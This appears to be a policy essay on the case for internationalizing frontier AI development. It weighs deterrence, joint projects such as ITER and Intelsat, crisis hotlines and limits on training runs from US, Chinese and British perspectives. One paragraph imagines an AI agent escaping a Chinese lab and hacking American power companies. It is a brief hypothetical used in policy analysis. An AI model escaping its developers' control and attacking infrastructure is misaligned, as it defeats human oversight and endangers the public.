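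More than 1,300 AI workers have called for the United States to slow down, according to ChinaTechNews. Some officials in the Trump administration have replied, "What about China?" The question is fair, but asking it can end the discussion too early. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that equating AI leadership with national security turns ordinary policy choices into questions of national survival, and that large AI companies have adopted the same language. A ministry should therefore check whether a security argument against a joint project comes from its own analysts or from a company that would lose business.

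### The case for keeping AI national

A lead in AI can prevent attacks. A country with better AI may be able to repair its networks faster, see an attack coming and threaten a stronger response. Evan Medeiros, a former National Security Council official, thought the American advantage had made China more willing to talk. If so, giving up the lead before signing an agreement would remove China's reason to sign one.

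Deterrence of this kind is harder with AI than with nuclear weapons, though, because a government has to convince its rival that the threat is real. The United States could do that with a bomb by testing it publicly, but if it demonstrated a secret way into Chinese power stations, Chinese engineers would close it. Deterrence between nuclear powers has also rested mainly on weapons that could survive a first strike, rather than on a lead of a few months.

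A joint body may also be slow. Seven members, including the United States, China, Russia and the European Union, signed the agreement for the ITER fusion reactor in 2006 and hoped to start it about ten years later. In 2024 the project announced that research would begin in 2034. One cause of the delay is that members build many of the parts themselves and ship them to France for assembly. A few months' delay would matter little for a fusion reactor but could erase the American lead in AI.

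Intelsat moved much faster. It launched its first satellite in April 1965, less than eight months after its founding, because the American company COMSAT managed the work and had already ordered the satellite. A joint AI project that gave development to one existing company, as the Forethought plan would, might move at a similar pace. Deploying a model would still require a vote. Some delay would be useful because it would give testers more time, but it would harm an agency waiting for a model to repair a network under attack.

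Cheating by a member of a joint project is more dangerous than cheating by an outsider, because the member's staff learn the project's methods. Using those methods, a secret programme with a fifth of the project's compute could overtake it during a year-long pause. A joint project therefore needs to inspect its own members, which brings back many of the agencies' objections.

Governments might get much of the benefit of internationalizing frontier AI while giving up less. In Doha, Metreweli called for safety testing with China and said, "We can agree on crisis hotlines and incident reporting" (Europeans TODAY, *Why MI6's chief wants to talk to China about AI risks*, 2026), although she still considers China a security challenge for Britain. *UK spy chief seeks AI crisis hotlines with China* (Lin, 2026) reports that she also asked US and Chinese developers to open their models to independent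 testing before release. She announced no agreement, but Trump and Xi have already agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents.

Suppose an AI agent escapes from a Chinese laboratory and starts breaking into American power companies. With a hotline, Beijing could quickly admit what had happened and help stop the agent, and Washington might not mistake the break-ins for an attack. But the hotline wouldn't prevent the escape, or give either country a reason to train its next model more slowly.

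Limits on the largest training runs would deal with the race more directly. They need inspectors, but they don't require anyone to share weights, hire foreign staff or ask partners for permission to use a model. They may therefore achieve most of the reduction in danger between rivals that a joint project would, while requiring the agencies to give up much less. A joint project would also give allies access to models and give researchers somewhere to study dangerous systems together while everyone else holds back. That shared research could be very valuable if governments thought they would eventually need superintelligence or would have to learn how to control it.

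### What the balance looks like from Washington, Beijing and London

The United States would get the worst bargain from an allied project in which its partners had votes. It would share control of its best models with countries that pose little danger to it, while China stayed outside. The main safety gain would come from ending competition among American companies, which the United States could do alone. The Pentagon's objection to the Forethought plan is therefore fairly strong, unless the project leads allies to make concessions on chips that they would otherwise refuse.

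An agreement with China would do the United States more harm if China cheated, but only such an agreement could greatly reduce the danger of war between them. Its value to the United States depends on how long the American lead in AI will last. If the US government expects to stay six months ahead indefinitely, it might prefer to keep competing, but if it expects China to catch up next year, it would do better to negotiate now, while it still has something to offer.

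China, by contrast, should find limits on training attractive while it is behind, because a common ceiling would let it catch up with the United States as far as the ceiling. If it took the lead, it would have the same reasons to refuse them that Washington has now. The two governments are most likely to agree when the gap is small and neither is sure who will be ahead in a year. An American-led allied project could make agreement harder by persuading Beijing that its rivals were combining against it. Offering China a minority share might not change Beijing's mind, since China would hold no part of the encrypted weights under the Forethought plan.

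Britain has no frontier lead to protect, and other countries' models can harm it whether or not it joins an international project. In the week of Metreweli's speech, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that a cyber attack on the Department for Work and Pensions had been "AI-enabled". Some of the department's services were still offline a week after the attack. A joint project could give Britain better models for defence and some say in how other countries build theirs, so it has more to gain and less to lose than the United States.

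Britain's technology secretary warned in a speech at RUSI, a London defence institute, that the country must shape its own AI future or be left at the technology's "mercy and whim". She wanted to work more closely with other middle powers while keeping a deep relationship with the United States. These aims would conflict if the middle powers started a joint project that Washington opposed. British intelligence agencies depend heavily on American intelligence, so they might advise against such a project even if it gave Britain better AI.
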